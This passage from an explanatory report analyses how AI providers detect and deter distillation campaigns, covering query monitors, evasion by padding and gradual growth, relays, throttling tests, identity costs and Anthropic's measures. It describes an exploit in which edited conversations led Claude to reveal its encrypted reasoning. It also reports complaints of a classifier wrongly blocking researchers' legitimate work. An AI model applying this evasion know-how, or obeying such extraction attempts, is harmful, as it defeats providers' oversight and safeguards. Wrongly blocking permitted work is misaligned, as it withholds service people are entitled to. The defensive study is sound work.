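further useful queries. In Khilar's example, p is 1.48% and the campaign sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in total. Ordinary users would include about 291 useful queries among that many, and the attacker can add about 51. Sending four times as many queries would only double that number.

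This would set a query budget for the whole campaign, however many accounts it used. But the formula assumes the defender already knows which accounts to watch. If not, an attacker can imitate the rare users who ask mostly useful questions, about 0.25% of active accounts in Khilar's data. On a service with 100,000 accounts, about 14 such extra accounts could go unnoticed for twelve weeks. If each sent 33 queries a week, the average in Khilar's campaigns, and nearly all were useful, they would collect about 5,500 useful answers, more than a hundred times the 51 in the first calculation.

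### A test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised IP address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, because repeated adjustments on the same weeks can make a detector look better than it is. The 31 weeks before the test period provided the history for the thresholds.

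Khilar inserted campaigns of 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user. Plain campaigns sent questions from MetaMathQA, a public set of generated mathematics problems. In padded campaigns, half the queries were real users' prompts on any subject. A third kind sent only real users' prompts, but with more mathematics than usual. According to the theory, this kind is the hardest to detect.

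The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm when the campaign was present but not in the same week without it. The second detector weights accounts by the size of their deviations, the third scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score, and the fourth searches for topics with unusually many queries.

| Detector | False alarms | Plain | Padded | Real prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
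| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 57% | 4% |
| Selection by size | 1.8% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Queries per topic | 1.5% | 61% | 37% | 10% |

Detectors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns in the earlier weeks, so comparing accounts helped. Hollowed selection was the only method that detected padded campaigns well while keeping false alarms low. It caught 50% to 57% of them when Khilar repeated the test with different draws, 89% with another sentence encoder, and 96% when the monitor covered all of a week's active accounts instead of a sample.

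These rates are rough because 17 weeks is a small sample. The false alarms in the table's first three rows came from only two or three of those weeks.

The amount of benign coordination also changed between the two periods. To measure it, Khilar compared the strongest common pattern among real accounts with the strongest one after shuffling their queries. The ratio rose from 1.14 in the earlier weeks to 2.22 in the later ones. A provider can't assume that a threshold that worked last year still works, or that another service's users behave like its own.

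### Topics and evaluation scripts

The size-weighted detector apparently reacts to any group that asks unusually often about the same uncommon topic. Khilar had designed the score to recognise generated training data, which tends to cover a topic without repeating itself. But in the experiments for the earlier weeks, the detector caught campaigns of human-written school mathematics problems 94% of the time and generated ones 79% of the time.

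Companies that compare AI models produce the same pattern, because they send a standard set of test questions to each model. In the 17 later weeks, Khilar simulated honest customers who ran the school mathematics test GSM8K from several accounts. Hollowed selection flagged them in every week when they used ten accounts and in 34% of weeks when they used three. The size-weighted detector flagged them in almost 90% of weeks with either number of accounts. A test spread over many subjects triggered that detector in only 2% to 7% of the earlier weeks.

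The same bias toward narrow topics makes broad campaigns harder to detect. In the earlier weeks, the size-weighted detector caught 62% of campaigns that sent generated programming tasks, but only 1% of those that sent instructions from Alpaca, a collection covering many subjects. The campaigns Anthropic described are narrower than Alpaca but include many kinds of work.

An alarm therefore gives a human reviewer somewhere to start. In the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the size-weighted detector flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Khilar had inserted those campaigns, so this precision doesn't show how often an alarm on a real service would be caused by an evaluation script rather than an attack.

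### When the campaign is a small part of the traffic

In most of these tests, the campaign made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts the monitor examined. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up 0.05%. Khilar enlarged the population by combining accounts from different weeks and left the campaign unchanged. Khilar used the results to choose the thresholds for this experiment, to find out whether the campaigns were detectable at all.

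| Accounts | Campaign's share | Selection by size | Hollowed selection | Best of 20 groups | Best of 20 groups, padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% | 17% |

The campaign remained distinctive even in the largest population. When Khilar gave the size-weighted detector the true list of campaign accounts, the group scored above the threshold every time. The detector failed because it selected the wrong accounts. With more users, an ordinary group was more likely to share a stronger pattern than the campaign did, and hollowed selection examines only the strongest pattern.

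Scoring 20 groups solves much of that problem, but only with thresholds that no provider could set in advance. With thresholds based on past data, the best version had a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%, and it caught at most 10% of padded campaigns in populations of 5,000 or more. Khilar found no detector both reliable and sensitive when the campaign held 2.5% of accounts or fewer.

The almost 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's spring campaign would make up 2.5% of the accounts on a service with a million active accounts. The monitor might therefore be useful for a small provider or for a subset of accounts that already look suspicious, but there is no evidence yet that it would find a campaign among all the users of a large service.

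A campaign is easier to find from its queries if the provider has already linked some of its accounts by other means. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, added the 50 accounts whose deviations most resembled theirs, and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000 accounts. The test assumed the provider knew how many accounts to look for.

### What evasion costs the attacker

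Avoiding detection is of little use to an attacker who learns little from the answers. To measure how much an attacker would learn, Khilar trained a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems. The table shows its improvement after 3,000 queries, next to the results of the best detector.

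| Campaign | Weeks in which hollowed selection caught it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 10.4 |
| Padded | 50% to 96% | 7.6 |
| Problems reworded to resemble users' prompts | almost none | 4.4 |
| Real prompts only | at most 4% | 2.2 |

The campaigns that evaded every detector kept at most 42% of the plain campaign's gain. They ran short of prompts that were both useful and typical of real users. A language model rewrote 5,000 mathematics problems in the style of real users, but only 395 passed a classifier that distinguished rewritten prompts from real ones. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and one that writes better might remove much of this limit.

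The 42% figure comes from one small student model, one benchmark of 400 problems and two training runs. The evasive campaigns' gains amount to 4 to 18 extra problems solved. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs instead of a live model.

How much an attacker loses by padding its queries also depends on what its model can already do. Another student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from only 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900, so padding did not reduce its gain. It apparently had the skill already and learned mainly how to present its answers. The accused companies train far stronger models, which may already have much of the skill the companies want to improve. The results from Khilar's first student could therefore overstate how much these companies would lose by evading detection.

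The student learned about as much from a padded campaign as from a plain one half its size, so an attacker who can send twice as many queries can recover the loss. Khilar notes that attackers who adapted to SEAT, the account-level detector by Zhang and colleagues, had to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

Detection may come too late even when it succeeds. The monitor runs weekly, and Khilar's measurements suggest that a plain campaign would raise the student's score by 8.8 points by the end of its first week. That is twice the gain of the best evasive campaign, which used nearly twice as many queries. The simple weekly rule also raised a false alarm within 16 weeks in about a quarter of simulated runs without a campaign. A stricter rule keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%, but with it the size-weighted detector took three weeks to catch a plain campaign, and by then the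 student's score had risen by 12.7 points.

### Testing all the traffic together

A provider could avoid selecting accounts and ask only whether the traffic as a whole has changed. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested this with batches of 1,500 queries. Their detector turns queries into embeddings and compares each batch with past ordinary traffic using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

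MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between them.

If the average similarity is 0.50 both within and between the batches, the result is zero. If the average similarity between them falls to 0.45, the result is 0.10. The detector raises an alarm when the result exceeds 95% of those from comparing ordinary batches with each other.

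Liu, Guo and Dong tried 14 combinations of attack and ordinary queries, including medical questions and Wikipedia text. The detector falsely flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught 59.0% of batches in which attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. The result doesn't depend on how many accounts sent the attack queries, so splitting them across accounts doesn't help the attacker. But an alarm doesn't show the provider which accounts to investigate.

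Khilar ran a version of the same test on WildChat, and it did much worse. It produced false alarms in 11.6% of ordinary weeks, against a target of 1%, and caught 60% of plain campaigns. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues split each set of ordinary queries into a reference part and a test part, so both came from the same source and period. Real users' interests change from week to week, and a test for any change in traffic also detects those changes. The attack queries and settings also differed between the two papers.

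Liu and colleagues also tested how evading detection affects an attack, using a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. Two attackers that chose queries closer to ordinary traffic lowered detection from 84% to 70% and 78% when their share was 5%, but their copies' accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 67%. At a share of 10% or more, the detector still caught every batch. The researchers caution that they tried only these two attackers and that stronger ones could do better.

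### Past data that already contains a campaign

Both methods learn what is normal from past traffic, so a campaign already under way can distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the reference data. When attacks made up 1% of that data, the detector still caught most batches containing 10% attack queries. At 5%, it falsely flagged 62.7% of clean batches. It also caught only 0.3% of batches containing 5% attack queries, because they matched the contaminated reference.

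Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily over eight weeks of the monitor's history. Hollowed selection then caught 32% of plain campaigns, compared with 98% when they began abruptly. The version that scores 20 groups went from catching 89% to catching none. A longer history doesn't help enough, because the highest 1% of past scores determine a 1% threshold, and a single contaminated week out of 31 supplies about 3% of all past scores.

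Providers can keep using an old reference sample instead of updating it. In the earlier weeks, this raised the size-weighted detector's success against a gradually growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 5.2% because the sample no longer matched what ordinary users were asking. A provider that starts monitoring today may have no clean data, since the US agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024.

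### Relays and randomised throttling

A relay's prompts come from real customers, so it doesn't face the shortage that limited Khilar's evasive campaigns. If each of its accounts behaves just like an ordinary user, groups that match the campaign exist every week. This makes π equal to 1 in the earlier formula, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate catches the relay at most 1% of the time.

Real relays may be less convincing because an account that carries several people's conversations may jump between subjects more than one person would. A relay that forwards only the most valuable requests will also have an unusual mix of topics. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

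Khilar proposes an active test that doesn't depend on past traffic. The provider slows down a group of suspected accounts in some weeks and not in others, and checks whether other accounts take over their work.

1. The provider chooses the suspects and a separate set of accounts to watch, then decides by coin flip in which of the next twelve weeks to throttle the suspects. Leaving out the two schedules in which every week is the same, there are 4,094 possibilities.
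2. It measures how much more the watched accounts ask about the topic in question during or just after throttled weeks.
3. It recalculates that difference for every schedule it might have drawn. If the real schedule gives one of the 40 largest differences, the result is significant at the 1% level.

The logic is the same as in a randomised trial. If the watched accounts are unrelated to the suspects, their traffic would have been the same under any schedule, so we would not expect the real schedule to stand out. This holds despite trends, homework deadlines and contaminated history.

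In simulations with WildChat users, the test falsely detected a campaign in one of 120 runs that had none. When the suspects included about half of a campaign's accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its throttled work to the other half. Campaigns that didn't move the work escaped detection but lost 40% of their throughput.

Honest companies also switch to another account when one slows down. A simulated team of 20 accounts that did this triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. In the larger populations, the method would slow down roughly 16 to 42 innocent customers for each campaign it detected. Twelve weeks is also longer than several of the periods Anthropic described, such as Xiaomi's 20 days. A provider could use shorter blocks, but Khilar didn't test them.

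### Accounts that act together or take turns

Fraud researchers have long searched for accounts that act in lockstep, such as fake profiles that all endorse the same pages within a short time. Some methods compare timing, while others look for a dense block in a table of accounts and the items they acted on. Fraudar looks for a dense block by repeatedly removing the least suspicious accounts and items until such a block remains. It gives popular items less weight, so a fraudster can't hide just by also endorsing popular pages.

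Khilar applied Fraudar to a table of accounts and query topics. It caught at most 1% of campaigns, with false alarms in 2.9% of weeks. Query topics are probably a poor substitute for pages or products. Fake reviewers all have to review the product they are promoting, but a campaign's accounts can ask different questions about a subject that many honest users also ask about.

Khilar (2026) points out in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, a preprint from November, that the accounts in a campaign often take turns instead of acting at the same time. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request through another account. At most eight requests are in progress at once, and the number hardly changes.

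To measure this, let X_i be the number of requests in progress on account i and N the total for the group. Then

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(X_i).

R is about 1 for unrelated accounts, because they vary independently. It rises above 1 when accounts are busy at the same moments. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and choose accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its system's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Such a classifier can miss accounts in the same pool whose requests look ordinary. If a provider has already identified part of a campaign, timing could help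 it find these accounts.

In a laboratory test with 742 accounts, Khilar started from a fifth of a group's accounts and used 20 minutes of timing data to rank all the others. When the programs chose accounts at random, a member of the group ranked above an unrelated account 92% to 95% of the time. For several other ways of sharing accounts, the figure was 64% to 81%. It was 100% for a simulated honest company that spread its work over ten of its own keys, so timing can show that accounts share software but not what the software is for.

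Khilar also analysed three hours of real traffic from a public record of requests to AI models. The method found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, whose members made almost the same number of requests. Khilar concluded that both groups were relays. One of them was found only in a search that Khilar added after seeing the first results.

Some campaigns leave no trace in the timing of their queries. If each program always uses the same account, the timing is identical to that of honest customers running long jobs. A relay that forwards independent customers' requests through randomly chosen accounts can also produce the same timing as unrelated users. Khilar proves that no timing test can reliably separate either pattern from honest traffic with the same timing.

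The November preprint includes a much faster test similar to the throttling test. The provider delays the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. If a program waits for the answer before sending its next request through a different account, that request arrives late too. In laboratory runs of about 40 minutes, the test linked the two halves of most groups that switched accounts after every answer, but it failed when the programs waited a random time of two seconds or more between requests. It also linked the honest company's keys about as clearly as those of the simulated campaigns.

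## Making identities expensive: verification, linkage and bans

A provider can identify a suspicious group of accounts from their queries and timing, but banning them achieves little if the attacker can replace them cheaply. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of reseller networks that opened a new account after every ban. The value of a ban depends on how much the replacement account costs and how many answers that account collects before it is banned too.

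### A cost model

The earlier formula for what an attacker spends on accounts leaves out the price of the queries. With a price p per query, a cost c per identity and b queries from each identity before a ban, an attack that needs Q queries costs about

Qp + (Q/b)c.

Suppose an attacker needs a million queries at one cent each, and an identity costs $5. The queries cost $10,000. If each identity lasts 1,000 queries, the attacker needs 1,000 identities, which cost $5,000. If each lasts only 100 queries, the attacker needs 10,000 identities, which cost $50,000.

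The average cost of a query is p + c/b, where p is the price of a query, c is the cost of an identity and b is the number of queries an identity makes before it is banned. Halving b therefore raises the attacker's cost as much as doubling c. But a more expensive sign-up check burdens every honest newcomer, while a faster ban burdens only the customers whom the provider bans by mistake. If a copy of the model is worth $1 million to the attacker, then at b = 1,000 the attack loses money once an identity costs more than $990, which few providers could ask a student to spend on opening an account. At b = 100, the threshold falls to $99.

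Rate limits determine how much an attacker can collect before a ban. Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. At 1,000 requests a minute, which Anthropic allows on its standard tiers, an account could send 120,000 queries in two hours, and a $5 identity would add less than a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each. At ten requests a minute, it could send only 1,200, and the identity would add about 0.4 cents to each. A provider that bans quickly gains from keeping new accounts on low limits, although honest new users whose software sends many requests would have to wait.

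Free credits can make an extra identity profitable. Suppose every new account comes with $10 of credit, enough for 1,000 queries, and still costs $5 to open. An attacker who uses up the credit on 1,000 accounts gets the million queries for $5,000, half the cost of buying them through one paying account. If the provider bans each account after 100 queries, the attacker gets only $1 of credit from each and has to spend $50,000 on accounts. A provider can also avoid the problem by offering less credit than an identity costs. The resellers described earlier charge well below the official price, which suggests that free credits and their other income are worth more to them than their accounts cost.

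### What an account costs

Many online services check a new user's phone number by sending it a code. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards charge a fee to receive that code on someone else's behalf. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these fees daily in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms.

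The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns of the table apply them to the million-query attack.

| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification | 1,000 accounts (b = 1,000) | 10,000 accounts (b = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | $32,400 |
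| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | $800 |

Phone verification with American numbers would have cost about $6,500 for the almost 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's spring campaign, or roughly a fiftieth of a cent per exchange. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers behind the index, called such costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

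The index covers social media, shops and other commercial platforms, so its averages are only a rough guide to the price of an account with an AI company. The average price of a verification also varied by platform, at $0.08 for Meta and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The methodology page on the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index site puts a typical verification at around 50 cents. Even at a dollar each, 1,000 verifications would add only a tenth to the attacker's $10,000 bill for queries.

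A cheap verification doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block the virtual numbers that communications companies sell in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent verification would cost about $1.24 per working account at the lower success rate and 29 cents at the higher one.

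An attacker can buy phone numbers from the cheapest country that the provider accepts, so the high price of Japanese numbers doesn't protect a service that also accepts British ones. Governments can try to raise the price, and the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

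The attacker also needs internet addresses that don't expose the accounts. Residential proxy services usually charge by the amount of data, so spreading the same traffic over more addresses need not cost more. If a query and its answer take 20 kilobytes, a million of them take 20 gigabytes, which would cost $100 at an assumed price of $5 a gigabyte. Long coding sessions could use 25 times as much data and cost $2,500. Some SIM farms also route web traffic through mobile networks, so one supplier can provide both the phone number and the address.

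Attackers can also buy accounts that have already passed the checks. *SecuritySnack*, by the security company DomainTools, describes a shop that sells trusted Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300, and a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that have passed real-name verification. It also lists a seller of AWS accounts, which are relevant here because AWS sells access to Claude.

A thief who takes over a real customer's account can skip sign-up. ITmedia's *「パスワードを変えた」「2段階認証も有効にしている」* reports that criminals used malware to steal logged-in Claude sessions from people's computers and use up their allowances. One victim had two-step login switched on, but it didn't help because the stolen session was already logged in. The report relies mainly on one user's post and an email from Anthropic, so it doesn't show how common these thefts are.

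### What stronger checks add

A payment check lets the provider compare card numbers across accounts, but virtual cards weaken the comparison because one person can obtain many numbers. A deposit would be harder to avoid. If every customer had to deposit $50 and lost it after a ban, a million queries at b = 1,000 would cost the attacker another $50,000. Honest customers would get their deposits back when they left, unless the provider had banned them by mistake.

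A document check compares a passport or identity card with a photograph or video of the person presenting it. If the provider accepts each document only once, the attacker needs a different person, or a convincing forgery, for each account. The phone market offers some evidence that document checks raise prices. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. It doesn't separate the two effects, so the document rules may explain only part of the difference.

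A provider that verifies organisations can ask for company registration, a tax number, a website and a named person who answers for the account. These checks slow down anyone building up many identities, but a shell company can pass them. Companies also expect much higher limits than individuals, which can undo the benefit. In the next table, the price of the phone check comes from the index and the other figures are invented.

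| Check | Cost of an identity, c | Queries before a ban, b | Identity cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | $0.26 | 100 | 0.26 cents |
| Identity document | $50 | 10,000 | 0.5 cents |
| Registered company | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 cents |

The company identity costs the most to obtain but is the cheapest way to extract the model. An attacker will choose the check with the lowest cost per allowed query (c/b), so a provider makes extraction cheaper if it raises a customer's limit a hundredfold for passing a check that costs only 20 times as much. It can avoid this by raising limits slowly as a customer builds up a history, or by watching its largest customers more closely so that a dishonest one doesn't reach the full allowance.

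Stronger checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The provider or a contractor has to handle copies of passports, and a leak would expose ordinary customers. People without a passport, a bank card or a recent phone may lose access. Others, such as journalists who use a model to analyse leaked documents, have good reasons to stay anonymous.

None of these checks shows who benefits from the account. An attacker can pay a thousand students to verify accounts with their own documents and hand over the passwords. Every document is genuine and belongs to a different person, so the provider correctly counts a thousand people, but one attacker controls all their accounts. The cost c is then what the students charge.

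### Linking accounts into one budget

Linkage means treating accounts with the same operator as one customer. If ten accounts share a payment card and each may make 1,000 queries, the provider can limit all ten to a combined 1,000 instead of 10,000, so the extra nine give the attacker no additional queries.

Linkage also makes bans more expensive for the attacker. If the provider detects a group of ten linked accounts after the group has sent 1,000 queries, and bans them all, the attacker loses ten $5 identities for 1,000 answers. At that rate, a million queries would cost $50,000 in identities instead of $5,000. To prevent this, the attacker has to give every account its own card, phone number, device and internet address, so c becomes the cost of the whole set.

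A simple way to link accounts is to connect any two that share a detail, then merge all accounts that are connected directly or through other accounts. However, people often share details for ordinary reasons. Two students may share a university's address, and one of them may share a card with a parent, whose office address is shared by hundreds of colleagues. Merging all their accounts would put several hundred strangers under one query limit.

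The provider therefore has to consider how often unrelated customers share each detail. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to one campaign. Then only about one in a million pairs of accounts consists of two campaign accounts. If half of those pairs share an internet address, compared with one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, a shared address multiplies the odds of a common operator by 5,000, but only to about 1 to 200. If half of the campaign's pairs share a card, compared with one in ten million unrelated pairs, a shared card raises the odds to about 5 to 1.

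If the two details were independent, the odds would be about 25,000 to one that a pair of accounts sharing both belonged to the campaign. They often aren't independent, since members of a household share both a card and an address. A provider could ask the holders of such accounts for further proof before merging or banning them. The provider also has to allow customers to run several accounts openly, because large companies often need separate ones for different departments.

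### Counting people without naming them

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. The issuer, which might be a government or a bank, checks the person once. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are, so the website can limit each person to one account.

Suppose the credential contains a secret number s. The holder's device calculates a pseudonym F(s, service name), where F is a function whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know s. The device sends the service this pseudonym and a zero-knowledge proof that an approved issuer certified s and that the device calculated the pseudonym correctly. The proof doesn't reveal s. A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given service, so they can't open a second account or return after a ban.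 They get a different pseudonym at another service, so the two services can't match their records.

An anonymous rate-limited credential hides even more, because the service can't tell which requests came from the same person. One version uses blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. The issuer gives each verified person a fixed number of signed tokens a month, and each request uses up one. An example with small numbers shows how the issuer can sign a token without seeing it. The arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33.

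1. The customer chooses the token 5 and a secret mask, 2. The issuer's public exponent is 3, so the customer sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The issuer signs by raising 7 to its private exponent, which is also 7, and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The customer divides by the mask and gets 14, the signature on the original token.
4. To use the token, the customer sends 5 and 14. The service calculates 14³, gets a remainder of 5 and accepts the request. It records the token so that nobody can use it again.

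The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't connect the token to the customer. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token first to prevent forgeries. Another design avoids issuing tokens one by one. For the i-th request in a month, the device sends the tag F(s, month, i) and proves that i is no greater than B, without revealing s or i. To make an extra request, a customer would have to reuse a value of i, which would produce a tag the service has already seen.

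These designs can enforce a query budget exactly, but the provider can't tell which requests came from the same person, so it can't run a detector that compares an account's queries or ban a customer after noticing something suspicious. Giving each customer a new pseudonym every month would be a compromise, because the provider could study a month of someone's queries together and refuse them service for the rest of that month.

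Credentials don't stop people from renting out their access either. If each person may make 1,000 queries a month, an attacker can finish a million-query attack in a month by paying 1,000 people for their allowances. At $5 each, the identities would again cost $5,000. People might charge much more if a ban permanently ended their own access, but a permanent ban is also the harshest penalty for someone whose credential was stolen.

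If a provider accepts personhood credentials from five issuers that don't compare records, one person may be able to collect five. Accepting only one issuer shuts out anyone whom that issuer can't or won't verify. Personhood credentials also fit business customers poorly, because one company's software may make requests on behalf of thousands of people.

### Anthropic's October measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes methods that cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%, according to "early evidence". The methods focus on the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. The Tribune quotes the company as calling transcripts of this reasoning the most valuable data for training a copy.

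Anthropic's API gives customers the full transcripts of Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and customers send them back with each new message so that Claude can continue its work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how attackers exploited this. By editing the conversation that preceded a transcript, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

The API now checks that a transcript comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match, unless the customer has chosen to have the transcript removed. On four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the rule covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Exempting older accounts made them more useful to attackers than new ones. On two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude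 Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account.

A second restriction applies directly to Sybil accounts. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and two other models, only the account that created a transcript, or one linked to it, can use the transcript. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. If an unlinked account sends the transcript, the API drops it and responds without it. Previously, an attacker whose account was banned could move its encrypted transcripts to another account and extract the reasoning there. Now a ban also makes any transcripts not yet decrypted useless to the attacker. In the cost model, this loss adds to c. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic also stops older models, which have weaker protections, from reading the transcripts of newer ones.

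The third defence, the two-stage classifier, checks for both direct and indirect requests for Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has already blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or repeat it between tags. The company says internal and external teams tested the filters and that it fixed the weaknesses they found.

Anthropic uses bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests against operators who persist. To find related accounts, it compares their payment methods and the wording, repetition and timing of their requests. Since 24 September, it has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, if the filter that blocks them has an error rate below 0.1%.

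Charging for blocked requests makes it expensive to keep trying new wordings. Suppose only one attempt in ten gets past the filter, so a million useful answers take ten million attempts. If each account lasts for 1,000 attempts, the attacker needs 10,000 accounts at $5 each, or $50,000. If blocked requests are free and the successful ones cost $10,000, the attacker pays $60,000 in total. If blocked requests are charged at the same rate as successful ones, the total rises to $150,000. But the charge won't deter someone who pays with free credits or a stolen key.

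### What the reported results do not show

According to The Straits Times, the fall of 90 to 99% refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. Some headlines described it instead as a fall in the number of attacks, but the number of tokens extracted could fall by 90% even if attackers made as many attempts as before.

Anthropic made the measurement itself and can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose it detected all 100 million tokens of extraction before the change and detects five million afterwards, a 95% fall. If attackers have meanwhile learned to take another 20 million unnoticed, the true fall is only 75%. KultureGeek points out that the figures also don't show whether attackers have moved to other providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences.

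Stealing less of Claude's reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce what a copied model learns by the same amount. Attackers can still train on Claude's final answers, and Anthropic's research suggests they may need fewer exchanges than they used to collect.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers adapted their methods to try to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need an average of 500 attempts per success instead of about two. The test is better evidence about determined attackers than Anthropic's traffic figures, but it is also internal. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, and measured only the recovery of protected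 reasoning.

If the false-positive rate of less than 0.1% applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 of every million honest requests set off the classifier. At exactly 0.1%, with independent errors, a programmer whose coding agent sends 1,000 honest requests has a 63% chance of having at least one blocked. At the same rate, if one request in a thousand is an attack and the classifier catches every attack, about half of the requests it blocks are honest. An average over all customers can also hide a much higher rate among people whose work resembles distillation.

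Two public complaints show what such a problem might look like. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, said Claude mistook his set theory research for distillation, according to Kiến Thức's *CEO Epic Games nổi giận vì Claude chặn nhầm yêu cầu*. He said he had used a company account for only one or two hours a day. Shao, a doctoral student in Hong Kong, said Anthropic ended his sessions and moved him to an older model while he was using Claude to manage another model's training. He said an open model, not Claude, had produced his training examples. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not commented and that the story relied on the student's own account. Neither complaint can confirm or refute an error rate, but both men were easy to identify, so stricter identity checks would not have prevented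 either dispute.

The measures also cost Anthropic money. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That makes its claim to have acted against large customers more believable, although outsiders can't check how much of the traffic came from distillers.

### One model, several sellers

An attacker who can buy the same model from several sellers gets a separate allowance from each, so one set of identity details can yield more queries. If Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft each allowed 1,000 Claude queries before a ban, a set that worked at all four would yield 4,000. A million queries would then take 250 sets instead of 1,000, and at $5 a set the identities would cost $1,250 instead of $5,000.

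Attackers can realistically reuse the details. Anton Dek, a co-author of the Cambridge research, says a single SIM card can be used for hundreds of platforms, and that vendors profit from the extra uses. Anthropic said in February that reseller networks already spread their traffic across its API and other companies' clouds. An attacker can also send most of the traffic through whichever seller has the weakest checks.

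A developer can apply some protections wherever customers buy access to its model. Anthropic's rule against edited conversations covers accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as accounts held directly with Anthropic. The automatic links between accounts work only within one AWS organisation or one Google Cloud organisation, so they wouldn't reveal that an AWS customer and a Google customer are the same party. Evidence of that may be in payment and sign-up records that each cloud company keeps separately.

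Sharing those records would increase the number of identities an attacker needs. If all four sellers cancelled an identity once the attacker had used it for 1,000 queries in total, the million-query attack would again need 1,000 sets of details. Shared data can also expose patterns that no company sees alone. A card that pays for two accounts at each of five companies looks ordinary to each of them, but ten accounts on one card would probably prompt a closer look.

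In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended more sharing among model developers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell access, according to MeriTalk. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information on preventing distillation attacks. Cooperation matters because an attacker who wants a better coding model can collect half of its examples from Claude and half from GPT, so that each developer sees only half of the campaign.

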